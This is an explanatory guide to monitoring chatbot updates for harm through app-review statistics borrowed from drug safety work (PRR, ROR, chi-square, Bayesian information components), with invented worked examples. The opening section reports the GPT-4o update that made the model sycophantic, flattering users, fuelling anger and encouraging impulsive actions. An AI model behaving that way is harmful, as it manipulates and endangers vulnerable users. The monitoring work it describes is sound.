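The best-documented case of a potentially harmful server-side change is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please the user. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour could raise safety concerns, including about mental health. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

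The sycophancy came from training. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the new score, combined with other changes, weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

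Before release, the model's results on OpenAI's prepared test questions generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the deployment tests measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' unease and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

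The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it proactively, but it published a release note on the 25th that mentioned better handling of memories, better problem-solving and "subtle changes to the way it responds". A reader of that note would have had no reason to look for complaints about flattery or encouragement of bad decisions.

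By Sunday 27 April, early use and feedback had made the problem clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, changes on OpenAI's servers had moved users from the old model to the new one, then to the new one with different instructions, and then back to the old one.

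### How a table by app version hides the change

In an invented example, a chatbot receives 1,000 reviews a day for 28 days. All its users switch from app version 7.5 to 7.6 after day 14. A faulty model runs on the servers from day 13 to day 16, and during those four days harm complaints rise from 0.4 to 1.2 percent of reviews.

| Reviews grouped by | Reviews | Harm complaints | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
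| App version 7.5 (days 1–14) | 14,000 | 72 | 0.51% |
| App version 7.6 (days 15–28) | 14,000 | 72 | 0.51% |
| Usual model (days 1–12 and 17–28) | 24,000 | 96 | 0.40% |
| Faulty model (days 13–16) | 4,000 | 48 | 1.20% |

The two app versions look identical, even though the faulty model tripled the share of complaints. They would also look identical if some users kept 7.5 while others moved to 7.6, since both groups would be talking to the same model.

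If all four faulty days had fallen within version 7.6, its share would have been 0.63 percent, about 1.6 times the 0.40 percent for 7.5. An analyst might then have noticed the increase and wrongly blamed the app update.

A short formula covers all these cases. Let *R* be the true ratio of complaint shares between the faulty model and the usual one. Let *p* be the fraction of the new app version's reviews that come from people using the faulty model, and *q* the same fraction for the old app version. Then

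observed ratio = (1 + *p*(*R* − 1)) / (1 + *q*(*R* − 1)).

In the table, *p* and *q* are both one seventh, so the ratio is 1 however harmful the model is. By the same formula, a staged rollout also pulls the ratio toward 1. If a company gives the faulty model to only 10 percent of users of the new version and to nobody else, a true ratio of 3 becomes 1.2. At 50 percent, it becomes 2. Staged rollouts limit how many users a bad change can reach, but they also make the change much harder for an outsider to detect in reviews.

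### What companies announce in 2026

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. Its 2026 release notes do include small changes, such as a 16 March entry on an update meant to stop GPT-5.3 Instant from ending answers with teasers for what it could say next. But the notes are not always prompt. The cut in thinking time on 10 January accidentally affected the Extended setting, which users choose for longer reasoning, and OpenAI didn't explain this until it reversed the mistake on 4 February.

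Short-lived changes may appear in the notes only after they have ended. In June 2025 OpenAI reported that it had deployed a version of o4-mini less than a week earlier and then withdrawn it because automated monitoring had detected more content flags. The notes have no separate entry for the deployment.

Anthropic's *Release notes* list new models, such as Fable 5.1, launched on 1 September 2026. Anthropic also publishes dated system prompts for its Claude apps, which can reveal changes that a list of models would not. The programmer Simon Willison compares these prompts automatically once a day. *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) gives the example of Haiku 4.5, which received a new prompt on 18 January 2026 without a new version number. In another comparison, which Willison had a language model summarise, Fable 5.1's prompt no longer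 had explicit rules against inviting users to keep talking. Someone monitoring complaints about emotional dependence would want the date of that change, even though removing a written rule does not prove that the model behaves differently.

The published prompts are incomplete, however. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for current models. It uses that version in some chats with web search turned off, and uses unpublished versions in other chats.

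Google's *Release Notes* for the Gemini app list new models by name and date, such as Gemini 3.6 Flash on 21 July 2026. They also list two experimental features that Google gave to "different subsets of users" in November 2025, but do not identify the subsets. An outsider could not tell from any of the three companies' notes exactly which model a particular reviewer had used.

### Building a record of model changes

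The analyst can still build a useful second exposure variable by recording which model was probably running when each review was written. This record starts as a dated log, and the entries below come from OpenAI's notes and its account of the GPT-4o case.

| In effect | What changed | Who was affected | When OpenAI described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24–25 April 2025 | New GPT-4o, in stages | ChatGPT users of GPT-4o | 25 April, in vague terms |
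| Late 27 April 2025 | New instructions for GPT-4o | The same users | 2 May |
| 28–29 April 2025 | Return to the earlier GPT-4o, in stages | The same users | 29 April |
| 10 January–4 February 2026 | Less thinking time, by mistake | Users of the Extended setting in GPT-5.2 Thinking | 4 February |
| From 22 January 2026 | New default personality | Users of GPT-5.2 Instant | 22 January |
| From 7 October 2026 | GPT-6 Sol | Paying users | 7 October |
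| From 8 October 2026 | GPT-6 Luna | Free and Go users | 7 October |

The last column shows why the log needs revising. An analyst working on 28 April 2025 would not have known that the instructions had changed the night before, and would have had to reassign the reviews later.

Next, the analyst assigns each review to a model period by its date. Reviews from days when a rollout was under way should go in a separate "mixed" group, outside the main comparison. In the GPT-4o case, this leaves only Saturday and Sunday, 26 and 27 April, when nearly all the model's users had the new version. With 1,000 reviews a day and the shares from the invented example, those two days would produce 24 harm complaints instead of the usual 8. That difference is still visible, but a smaller app might not show any difference.

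At this scale, a difference of hours or days can put a complaint under the wrong model. Google records review times in UTC, whereas OpenAI's "late Sunday night" probably refers to San Francisco time, when it was already Monday in UTC. Some people also write a review several days after the conversation that upset them. Their complaints will fall in the following period and make the two models look more alike than they were.

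Repeated tests can catch changes that companies do not announce. For each broad group of harms, the analyst writes a fixed set of messages, such as one asking whether to stop taking a prescribed medicine, and sends them to the chatbot every day. The tests should go through the app itself, using both free and paid accounts. Anthropic says its changes to the app's system prompt do not apply to developers who connect to Claude directly, so tests run that way would miss those changes.

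The number of test messages matters because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose the chatbot normally answers 20 percent of them badly, and an update raises this to 40 percent. With 20 messages a day, the difference between a day before the update and a day after it would be about 1.4 times its standard error, which could easily be chance. With 200 messages a day, it would be about 4.5 times.

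Detecting a staged rollout also takes several test accounts. If a company gives a new model to a random 10 percent of users, a single account will probably miss it, but ten accounts have a 65 percent chance of including at least one that gets it. The tests also have to already cover the behaviour that changes. OpenAI had many tests in April 2025, but none of those it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy.

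An analyst who knows both the app version and the model behind each review can compare models within one app version. Among the invented reviews of app version 7.6, 24 of the 2,000 from the days with the faulty model were harm complaints (1.2%), compared with 48 of the 12,000 from later days (0.4%). The app update cannot explain this threefold difference, because all of these reviews are of the same version. A news story that broke on day 13 could still explain it, because everyone received the faulty model at once, leaving no users on the old one for comparison.

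## Comparing complaint shares

Once every review is labelled and assigned to a version, the analyst can compare the share of harm complaints in reviews of the version of interest with the share in a background set. The calculation is simple, but choosing the background reviews and deciding how large a difference deserves attention take more thought.

### The two-by-two table

In an invented example, version 8.2 of a chatbot app has 2,000 reviews, 24 of which are harm complaints. All earlier versions together have 38,000 reviews, 152 of which are harm complaints. The letters in the table are the usual names for the four counts.

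| | Harm complaints | Other reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 8.2 (foreground) | *a* = 24 | *b* = 1,976 | 2,000 |
| Earlier versions | *c* = 152 | *d* = 37,848 | 38,000 |
| Total | 176 | 39,824 | 40,000 |

Each review goes into only one of the four cells, even if it describes two harms. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the Use of Statistical Signal Detection Methods* (2006) applies the same rule to drug reports, because counting events instead of reports would make the results look more precise than they are. An analyst who builds a separate table for each kind of harm can still count the same review once in each table.

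### The proportional reporting ratio

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the share of complaints in the foreground divided by the share in the background:

PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] / [*c* / (*c* + *d*)] = (24 / 2,000) / (152 / 38,000) = 1.2% / 0.4% = 3.0.

In *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) developed the measure on the Yellow Card database, which holds the United Kingdom's spontaneous reports.

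With only 24 complaints about version 8.2, chance could easily have produced a few more or a few less. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well. Analysts calculate it on a logarithmic scale, where a doubling and a halving are equally far from no difference. The standard error of the PRR's natural logarithm is

*s* = √[1/*a* − 1/(*a* + *b*) + 1/*c* − 1/(*c* + *d*)] = √(0.0417 − 0.0005 + 0.0066 − 0.00003) = 0.218.

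Dividing and multiplying the PRR by exp(1.96 × *s*), which is 1.534, gives an interval from 1.96 to 4.60.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the first term, 1/*a*. Even an unlimited number of background reviews would only narrow the interval to between 2.02 and 4.47. The analyst has to wait for more reviews of version 8.2 to get a much more precise answer.

If the earlier versions have no complaints of the kind being compared, calculating the PRR requires dividing by zero. The EudraVigilance system displayed 99.9 in such cases, according to the 2006 guideline. The same problem would arise if a chatbot update caused a completely new kind of harm. Bayesian estimates handle zero counts better.

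### The reporting odds ratio

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares. The odds for version 8.2 are 24 harm complaints to 1,976 other reviews, and for earlier versions 152 to 37,848:

ROR = (*a*/*b*) / (*c*/*d*) = *ad* / *bc* = (24 × 37,848) / (1,976 × 152) = 3.02.

The standard error of its logarithm is √(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*), or 0.221, which gives an interval from 1.96 to 4.66.

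The two measures nearly agree because harm complaints are rare, but they can differ widely when the event is common. In the earlier invented table by type of harm, dangerous health advice accounted for 67 of the 96 harm complaints about version 7.4 and 6 of the 32 about version 7.3. Among harm complaints alone, the PRR would be 3.7 and the ROR 10.

Statisticians have disagreed about whether to prefer the PRR or the ROR. *The reporting odds ratio and its advantages over the proportional reporting ratio* (2004) argues that the PRR shares the weaknesses of an old measure that used death registers to compare the share of deaths due to one cause in different groups. It proposes treating the reports as a case-control study, in which researchers compare how many people with and without a disease were exposed to a suspected cause. For the chatbot, the analyst would compare how many harm complaints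 and how many other reviews concern version 8.2. Accidentally swapping the table's rows and columns would leave the ROR at 3.02 but change the PRR to 2.75.

*The reporting odds ratio versus the proportional reporting ratio* (Waller, van Puijenbroek and colleagues, 2004), a reply in the same issue of the journal, called the contest "deuce", the term for a tied score in tennis. Two of its four authors, Waller and Evans, had introduced the PRR. Later research made the dispute less important. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017), the measures perform about equally well with suitable thresholds, and the choice of thresholds affects the results much more than the choice of measure does.

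### The chi-square test

The chi-square test measures how far the table departs from what chance would produce if every version had the same share of harm complaints. Overall, 176 of the 40,000 reviews are harm complaints, or 0.44 percent, so version 8.2 would be expected to have 8.8. For each of the four cells, the analyst squares the difference between the actual and expected counts, divides by the expected count, and adds up the results. The first cell contributes (24 − 8.8)² / 8.8 = 26.3, and the other three add only 1.5. A single formula gives the same total, with *N* standing for the number of reviews:

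χ² = *N*(*ad* − *bc*)² / [(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)] = 27.8.

If the versions did not differ, chance would produce a value above 3.84 about 5 percent of the time, and a value of 27.8 or more about once in seven million.

The test relies on approximations that work poorly when counts are small. Yates's correction makes it more cautious by subtracting *N*/2 from the size of *ad* − *bc* before squaring. Here, the correction lowers chi-square from 27.8 to 26.0, which makes no practical difference, but for a version with 3 complaints in 200 reviews and the same background, it lowers chi-square from 6.0 to 3.5. Cutroneo and colleagues include the correction in their summary of the standard methods, but the formula in the 2006 guideline omits it, so a published chi-square value is hard to interpret unless the researchers say which form they used.

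Chi-square grows with the number of reviews, so a large value does not mean a large difference. With ten times as many reviews in every cell, the PRR would still be 3.0, but chi-square would rise to 278.

### The customary rule for an alert

The best-known rule for an alert requires at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-square value of at least 4. Version 8.2 easily meets all three. The rule comes from Evans and colleagues, who applied it to the 15 newly marketed drugs with the most reports in the United Kingdom. For 1996 to 1998, 481 drug-event pairs met the criteria. Of these, 70 percent were known reactions and 13 percent were probably due to the patients' underlying disease. The remaining 17 percent, about 80 pairs, needed further evaluation.

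These results show that the rule can find real side effects without creating an unmanageable amount of work, at least for heavily reported new drugs in one country. They don't show that 2, 4 and 3 are the best thresholds. The chi-square threshold of 4 is close to 3.84, the cutoff for significance at the usual 5 percent level, which is itself a convention. In 2006 the European Medicines Agency adopted nearly the same criteria for EudraVigilance, but described them as empirical and said no "gold standard" existed. Tan and colleagues call such thresholds ad hoc.

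Another common rule requires the lower end of the 95% interval to be above 1, in place of the conditions on the PRR and chi-square. The table shows both rules applied to three invented versions, each compared with the same 38,000 earlier reviews. The chi-square values include Yates's correction.

| Complaints and reviews | PRR (95% interval) | Chi-square | PRR at least 2, chi-square at least 4, 3 reports | Lower end above 1, 3 reports | Lower end above 1, 5 reports |
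|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 of 2,000 | 3.0 (1.96–4.60) | 26.0 | Alert | Alert | Alert |
| 3 of 200 | 3.75 (1.21–11.66) | 3.5 | No alert | Alert | No alert |
| 120 of 20,000 | 1.5 (1.18–1.90) | 10.8 | No alert | Alert | Alert |

The last row shows the older rule's main weakness for a popular app. Complaints have risen by half, probably not by chance, but the rule would not trigger an alert while the PRR stayed at 1.5, however many more reviews came in. The European Medicines Agency stated in 2017 that the lower end of the interval worked better alone than with an additional threshold for the ratio. To reduce false alerts, it recommended requiring more reports rather than a lower end well above 1, which could miss reactions that only moderately increase a patient's risk.

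In the supplement to *The impact of mandatory reporting of non-serious safety reports to EudraVigilance*, Candore, Monzon and colleagues tested rules based on the ROR against a list of known side effects. Requiring five reports instead of three cut the number of alerts by about a third, from 46,309 to 30,483, but the number that matched a known side effect fell by less than a tenth, from 4,577 to 4,143. Even with the stricter rule, only 13.6 percent of alerts matched one, though some of the others could have been side effects not yet recognised.

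Researchers still use both kinds of rule. *Pharmacovigilance of Androgen Receptor Pathway Inhibitors in Prostate Cancer*, a 2026 study, applies the three conditions from 2001 and also requires the lower end of the ROR's interval to be above 1. *Metabolic and Inflammatory Adverse Drug Reactions Associated with Amlodipine*, also from 2026, describes a rule that requires five reports and a lower end above 1, and attributes it to the EMA.

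Nobody has tuned these rules on chatbot reviews. A monitoring team could start with five complaints and a lower end above 1, then adjust the numbers to suit the number of alerts it has time to investigate. A single credible report that a chatbot encouraged suicide deserves to be read whatever the statistics are. A team that checks 15 kinds of harm in every new version will get some alerts by chance, whichever rule it uses.

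### What a PRR of 3.0 means

Chance is a poor explanation for version 8.2's PRR of 3.0. But the ratio compares shares, not risks, as in the earlier liver-injury example. Cutroneo and colleagues report that disproportionality measures correlate only weakly to moderately with actual risks, even for drug reactions that suit the comparison.

The confidence interval covers only random variation. Fusaroli and colleagues stress that it does not account for systematic bias, so a narrow interval can surround a misleading estimate. Suppose version 8.2 would normally have received 6,000 reviews, but the app stopped asking satisfied users to write one, and 4,000 reviews that reported no harm were lost. The same 24 complaints would make up 1.2 percent of the remaining 2,000 reviews instead of 0.4 percent of 6,000, and the PRR would rise from 1.0 to 3.0 without any additional harm.

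The calculation also treats every review as independent. If eight of the 24 complaints were copies of another complaint, removing them would lower the PRR to 2.0.

### How the background changes the answer

A PRR depends as much on the products used for comparison as on the product being studied. According to the EMA's 2017 guidance, the usual drug comparison assumes that the comparison products are diverse and mostly unrelated to the event. A database of thousands of medicines roughly meets this assumption, but earlier versions of one chatbot do not, because they are similar products that may share the same faults.

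The next table compares the same 24 complaints in 2,000 reviews with four invented backgrounds. "Same weeks" means the four weeks when people wrote the reviews of version 8.2.

| Background | Reviews | Harm complaints | Share | PRR for version 8.2 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All earlier versions | 38,000 | 152 | 0.40% | 3.0 (1.96–4.60) |
| Previous version only (8.1) | 5,000 | 40 | 0.80% | 1.5 (0.91–2.48) |
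| Earlier versions, same weeks | 1,000 | 5 | 0.50% | 2.4 (0.92–6.27) |
| Rival apps, same weeks | 60,000 | 600 | 1.00% | 1.2 (0.80–1.80) |

Only the first comparison produces an alert. The others are not necessarily wrong, because each answers a slightly different question.

### Earlier versions of the same app

Comparing version 8.2 with 8.1 rules out many alternative explanations, because the two versions have similar features and users, and their reviews were written close together in time. If complaints jump from 8.1 to 8.2, the analyst has a short list of changes to investigate.

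Comparing each version with the previous one can miss a gradual increase. If the share of complaints grew by 40 percent with each of five updates, it would end more than five times as high, yet each comparison would give a PRR of only 1.4. Something like this may be happening in the example, since version 8.1 already had twice the average share of complaints. The previous version can also be a poor baseline if it was unusually good or bad, or if a bug fix replaced it after only two days.

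Using all earlier versions as the background makes it steadier and reveals gradual increases. But those reviews may go back years, to when the chatbot had no voice mode or memory and attracted different users. A PRR of 3.0 could then mostly reflect changes in the app and its users since launch, rather than the effects of version 8.2.

Limiting the background to the past six or twelve months reduces this problem, often with little loss of precision. When the background contains four times as many complaints as the foreground, the standard error is only about 12 percent larger than it would be with an unlimited background. For the 24 complaints about version 8.2, that ratio requires 96 background complaints, which would come from about 24,000 reviews at the usual complaint share. The analyst could therefore discard the oldest third of the 38,000 reviews and lose very little precision.

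### Reviews from the same weeks

Reviews written in the same period by people still using an older version provide a baseline that controls for outside events such as price rises and news stories. Drug researchers sometimes match time periods too. *Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Lebrikizumab*, a 2026 study of an eczema drug, uses reports from the same period for that drug, the comparison drugs and the whole database.

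However, people who have not updated may differ from those who have. They may have older phones, use the app less or have deliberately avoided the new version. Their numbers also shrink as the update spreads. In the example, they wrote only 1,000 reviews, with five complaints, so the interval is wide, from 0.92 to 6.27. The comparison is much fairer if the developer releases the update to a random half of users first, because the two groups should then differ only in their version.

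Comparing a new version's reviews with reviews of older versions from the same weeks cannot reveal a change on the company's servers, but it can help show whether the app itself is responsible. If version 8.2 has a higher share of complaints than all earlier reviews, but not a higher share than older versions in the same weeks, the analyst should suspect the model or some outside event.

To investigate the model, the analyst can build the same two-by-two table by grouping reviews according to which model was in use at the time. For the earlier invented example of a faulty model (48 complaints in 4,000 reviews, against 96 in 24,000), the PRR is again 3.0, with an interval from 2.12 to 4.24. But when a company changes the model for all its users at once, the app's own reviews can't provide a background from the same days.

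### Rival apps

Reviews of other chatbots from the same weeks can fill that gap, because the people who wrote them did not receive the change, unless the rival app runs on the same company's model. Drug researchers also compare competing products. The amlodipine study, for instance, compares that blood-pressure drug with others for the same condition.

Chatbots are hard to compare because they have different users and purposes. People who use a companion app for romantic role-play will complain about different things from people who use a general assistant for homework. A crisis at a rival can also raise the background share of complaints and so lower the PRR. In the example, suppose one rival had been in the news for harming teenagers and contributed 400 complaints from 10,000 reviews. Without it, the background would be 200 complaints in 50,000 reviews, and the PRR for version 8.2 would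 rise from 1.2 to 3.0.

This has happened with drugs. Concerns about heart problems with the diabetes drug rosiglitazone led to many reports on it. In *Masking in Active Comparator Designs in Pharmacovigilance*, Bai, Douros and Gravel (2024) found that, for reports from 2007 to 2013, removing rosiglitazone changed the PRR for heart attack of a closely related drug, pioglitazone. The change was 41 percent when the background was the whole database and 1,800 percent when it was a narrow group of comparable drugs. An analyst who uses rival apps should therefore include several and recalculate the PRR with each one left out in turn.

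The PRR also cannot rank chatbots by safety. Cutroneo and colleagues advise against using disproportionality to compare drugs directly, because the comparison would be valid only if people reported on each drug equally readily. Users of different chatbots may differ at least as much in how readily they write reviews.

### Harms that every version shares

If a harm is equally common in every version, comparing versions can't reveal it. When the share of complaints is 1.2 percent in both foreground and background, the PRR is 1.2 / 1.2 = 1, and it would also be 1 if both shares were 10 percent. A chatbot that has always encouraged emotional dependence would therefore never trigger an alert for it, even if it hurt many people.

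Fusaroli and colleagues show how a shared side effect can make a drug look harmless. The leukaemia therapy tisagenlecleucel had 70 reports of anaemia, compared with 23 expected from the whole of VigiBase. Leukaemia itself causes anaemia, so they repeated the comparison using only reports on patients with leukaemia, and found 33 reports of anaemia where they expected 36. But the leukaemia reports included many on ibrutinib, imatinib and venetoclax, which are also associated with anaemia, so the second result could not rule out that tisagenlecleucel causes it.

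If the developer does not fix a new harm, later versions can share it. Suppose every version after 8.2 also has 2,000 reviews and 24 harm complaints. Version 8.3 has a PRR of exactly 1 compared with 8.2, and 2.7 compared with all earlier versions, because 8.2 is now part of the background. The PRR keeps falling as more harmful versions are added to the background, even though each has the same share of harm complaints. By the eighth harmful version it is 1.95, below the customary threshold of 2.

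An analyst can fix this by not adding versions to the background after an alert until someone has investigated the alert. With the background fixed at the 38,000 reviews from before version 8.2, every later version with the same problem would have a PRR of 3.0. For harms present from the beginning, the analyst needs to compare the app with rivals that do not share them, or look at the complaints themselves. Even with a PRR of 1, 24 of every 2,000 reviews could say that the chatbot hurt or endangered someone.

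### Choosing a background in advance

Research on drugs has not identified a background that is always best, and *Considerations on the use of different comparators in pharmacovigilance*, a review of the methods, describes the question as unresolved. *Comparators in Pharmacovigilance* (2024) tested several backgrounds on two well-studied pairs: the anticoagulant rivaroxaban with liver damage, and the diabetes drug canagliflozin with acute kidney injury. It treated any alert for either pair as false. False alerts for rivaroxaban appeared only when the researchers limited the reports to the period soon after its approval, and narrower backgrounds made these worse. For canagliflozin, narrower backgrounds did better than the whole database. The choice of time period had a considerable effect for both drugs.

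Cutroneo and colleagues recommend comparing against the whole database first, then checking the result against narrower backgrounds chosen beforehand for a stated reason. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is to screen each new version against all earlier versions from the past year, then check any alert against the previous version, older versions in the same weeks and several rival chatbots. The whole-database comparison is less trustworthy for chatbots than for drugs because the background consists of closely related versions of one product.

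The team should write down its main background before the new version's reviews arrive. Otherwise, someone could pick whichever of the example's four backgrounds suited them, reporting a PRR of 3.0 to raise an alarm about version 8.2 or 1.2 to defend it.

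## Bayesian estimates for rare complaints and many versions

Whichever background the analyst chooses, the PRR is unreliable for versions with few reviews. Suppose one of the earlier versions among the 40,000 invented reviews has only 100 reviews, two of which are harm complaints. The other 39,900 reviews include 174, so

PRR = (2 / 100) / (174 / 39,900) = 4.6.

This is higher than the PRR of 3.0 for version 8.2, which had 24 complaints in 2,000 reviews, but it means almost nothing. At the overall share of 0.44 percent, 100 reviews would include 0.44 harm complaints on average, and about 7 percent of versions this small would get two or more by chance alone. With one fewer complaint, the PRR would be 2.3. The 95 percent interval runs from 1.15 to 18, and even its lower end is too high because the formula works poorly with so few complaints.

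Requiring at least three or five complaints would exclude this version. Bayesian methods, which are more flexible, start from the assumption that a version resembles the others and move away from it only as far as the number of complaints justifies.

### What the neural network does

Bate and colleagues introduced the Bayesian Confidence Propagation Neural Network (BCPNN) in 1998. *A pipeline to extract drug-adverse event pairs from multiple data sources* explains the name. Each node in the network represents a feature, such as a drug or an event, and its activation is the probability that the feature is present. The connections between nodes have weights that depend on how often the features occur together. Passing activation along the connections updates the probabilities, hence "confidence propagation".

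Routine screening considers one drug and one event at a time. That leaves two nodes and one connection, so there is no real need for a network. The weight of the connection is the information component (IC). For a chatbot it would be

IC = log₂ [P(version and complaint) / (P(version) × P(complaint))].

The numerator is the probability that a review is of this version and contains a harm complaint. The denominator is what that probability would be if harm complaints were equally common in all versions. An IC of 0 means the two are equal, 1 means the combination is twice as common as expected, and 2 means it is four times as common.

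### Calculating the information component

The expected number of complaints, *E*, is the same as in the chi-square test: the version's reviews multiplied by all harm complaints and divided by all reviews. For version 8.2,

*E* = 2,000 × 176 / 40,000 = 8.8.

With *O* for the observed number of complaints, the formula in current use is

IC = log₂ [(*O* + 0.5) / (*E* + 0.5)].

The two halves act as prior data in which half a complaint was expected and half a complaint occurred, a ratio of 1. The result inside the brackets is a weighted average of the raw ratio *O*/*E*, with weight *E*, and 1, with weight 0.5. For version 8.2, the raw ratio gets 95 percent of the weight, and averaging lowers it only from 2.73 to 2.63. For the version with 100 reviews, the raw ratio gets 47 percent of the weight, and averaging lowers it from 4.55 to 2.66.

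The two versions therefore have almost the same IC, 1.40 and 1.41. What separates them is IC025, the lower end of the 95% credibility interval. Oracle's *Information Component computations* attributes the usual approximation to a 2013 paper by Norén, Hopstadius and Bate:

IC025 = IC − 3.3 / (*O* + 0.5)^½ − 2 / (*O* + 0.5)^(3/2).

This gives 1.40 − 0.67 − 0.02 = 0.71 for version 8.2 and 1.41 − 2.09 − 0.51 = −1.18 for the small version. An alert requires a value above zero, so only version 8.2 triggers one.

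*Disproportionality Functions for Pharmacovigilance* (Gauffin, 2025), the manual for a free software package, gives the exact method. The method models the true ratio with a gamma distribution, a family of curves for positive quantities, with shape *O* + 0.5 and rate *E* + 0.5. IC025 is the base-2 logarithm of the distribution's 2.5th percentile. The exact results are 0.76 and −1.18, so the approximation is good enough here. One version of Oracle's page has an error in the formula for the upper limit, with a minus sign where there should be a plus.

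The original 1998 method used different priors and a normal approximation. Using the formulas Tan and colleagues give for it, IC025 would be 0.74 for version 8.2 and −0.62 for the small version. These values lead to the same decisions, but published IC values can differ slightly depending on the formula.

The next table shows results from the current approximation for these two versions and two others from the comparison of PRR rules. The last row covers a new kind of harm, which six reviews of version 8.2 describe and no earlier review mentions.

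| Complaints and reviews | Expected | IC | IC025 | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 of 2,000 | 8.8 | 1.40 | 0.71 | Yes |
| 2 of 100 | 0.44 | 1.41 | −1.18 | No |
| 3 of 200 | 0.81 | 1.42 | −0.65 | No |
| 120 of 20,000 | 93.8 | 0.35 | 0.05 | Yes |
| 6 of 2,000, none in earlier versions | 0.30 | 3.02 | 1.61 | Yes |

The last row has no PRR, but it does have an IC, since *E* includes the new version's own complaints.

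The formula also never produces an alert from fewer than three complaints. Gauffin states that the observed count must exceed three, but exactly three complaints are enough if the expected number is below about 0.34.

### When one version has most of the reviews

Including the new version's complaints in *E* limits how high *O*/*E* can go, which matters more for chatbots than for drugs. A single drug usually makes up a tiny part of a database, but one app version can easily account for half the reviews. *O*/*E* then cannot exceed 2, and the IC cannot exceed 1, even if every complaint is about that version.

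In the earlier example, version 7.3 had 32 complaints and version 7.4 had 96, each in 10,000 reviews, so the PRR is 3.0. But *E* is 64, so the IC is 0.58, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.5. IC025 is 0.24, which still triggers an alert, but anyone reading the IC as a measure of size would think the increase was much smaller than threefold.

The analyst can instead calculate *E* from the background alone, as the PRR does. That gives 32 expected complaints and an IC of 1.57, close to a threefold increase. However, the interval treats *E* as known exactly, so this version of the IC is suitable only when the background has many complaints. Older versions in the same weeks had only five complaints in 1,000 reviews, and the interval for version 8.2's PRR against them included 1. For the same comparison, the background-only *E* would be 10 and IC025 would be 0.54, which would trigger an alert because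 the interval leaves out the uncertainty in the background.

### The Gamma-Poisson Shrinker

The IC always uses the same prior evidence of 0.5. The Gamma-Poisson Shrinker, which the statistician William DuMouchel introduced in 1999, estimates its prior from the whole table of counts. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* lists the BCPNN and an extension of the Gamma-Poisson Shrinker, used on the FDA's reports, as the two main Bayesian methods.

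For chatbot reviews, the method would work as follows:

1. Make a table with a row for each kind of complaint and a column for each version, and calculate *O* and *E* for every cell.
2. Assume that each cell has a true ratio of complaints to expected complaints, and that *O* varies randomly around that ratio times *E*, following a Poisson distribution.
3. Assume that the true ratios come from two groups, each described by a gamma distribution. One group usually contains most cells, with ratios near 1, and the other contains the few with higher ratios.
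4. Find the shapes and rates of the two distributions, and the fraction of cells in each group, that make the whole table of counts most likely.
5. For each cell, use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that it belongs to each group, and then estimate its ratio.

As an invented example, suppose the fourth step puts 95 percent of cells in the ordinary group, with shape 20 and rate 20, so their ratios average 1 and are rarely far from it. The other 5 percent are in the raised group, with shape 2 and rate 0.5, so their ratios average 4.

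For version 8.2, a count of 24 is about 80 times as likely for a cell in the raised group as for one in the ordinary group. This increases the probability that the cell belongs to the raised group from 5 to 81 percent. Each group's estimated ratio is (shape + *O*) / (rate + *E*), which gives 1.53 for the ordinary group and 2.80 for the raised group. The average of the two ratios, weighted by the probability of each group, is 2.6.

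For the small version, two complaints are only three times as likely if it belongs to the raised group, so the probability that it does rises from 5 to 13 percent, and the estimated ratio is 1.5. The IC gave the two versions nearly equal central estimates. This method gives them different ones because it uses the whole table to estimate how common large increases are, and here they are rare. If nearly half of the cells had raised ratios, the same two complaints would give the small version a higher estimate.

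Software usually reports a geometric mean of the ratio, which is slightly lower than the average calculated here, along with a lower limit.

### Newer ways of learning the prior

Two groups may not describe the table well. Tan and colleagues point out that drug databases contain many zeros for combinations that could not have occurred, such as an injection-site reaction to a tablet. Chatbot tables would have them too. For example, if a chatbot could not produce images before version 6, earlier versions would have no complaints about unrequested sexual images. These zeros can distort the fitted prior, so Tan and colleagues recommend checking for excess zeros before using the method. For chatbots, leaving out the impossible cells may be simplest.

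*Flexible Empirical Bayesian Approaches to Pharmacovigilance for Simultaneous Signal Detection* (2025) proposes more flexible priors. One approach lists many possible ratios and estimates from the data how common each is. Another does the same but requires the estimates to follow a smooth curve. A third starts with many gamma distributions, perhaps 100, and drops those the data do not support. In simulations, these methods estimated the ratios more accurately than older ones and detected signals about as well or better. They also need much less computing than some earlier flexible methods.

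More accurate estimates would help a monitoring team decide what to investigate first. An alert looks the same whether the ratio is 1.5 or 4. Two ratios of 1.5 can also differ greatly in reliability. In an example from Tan and colleagues, one has an interval from 1.05 to 4.95 and the other from 1.45 to 1.65.

However, the gain for finding alerts may be small. *Semantic Similarity-Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events* (Haguinet, Painter and colleagues, 2025) reports that more complex methods have not consistently outperformed the standard ones in real use. A chatbot's table is also far smaller than a drug database, so it is harder to learn a detailed prior from it. The IC is a sensible first choice because anyone can check it by hand.

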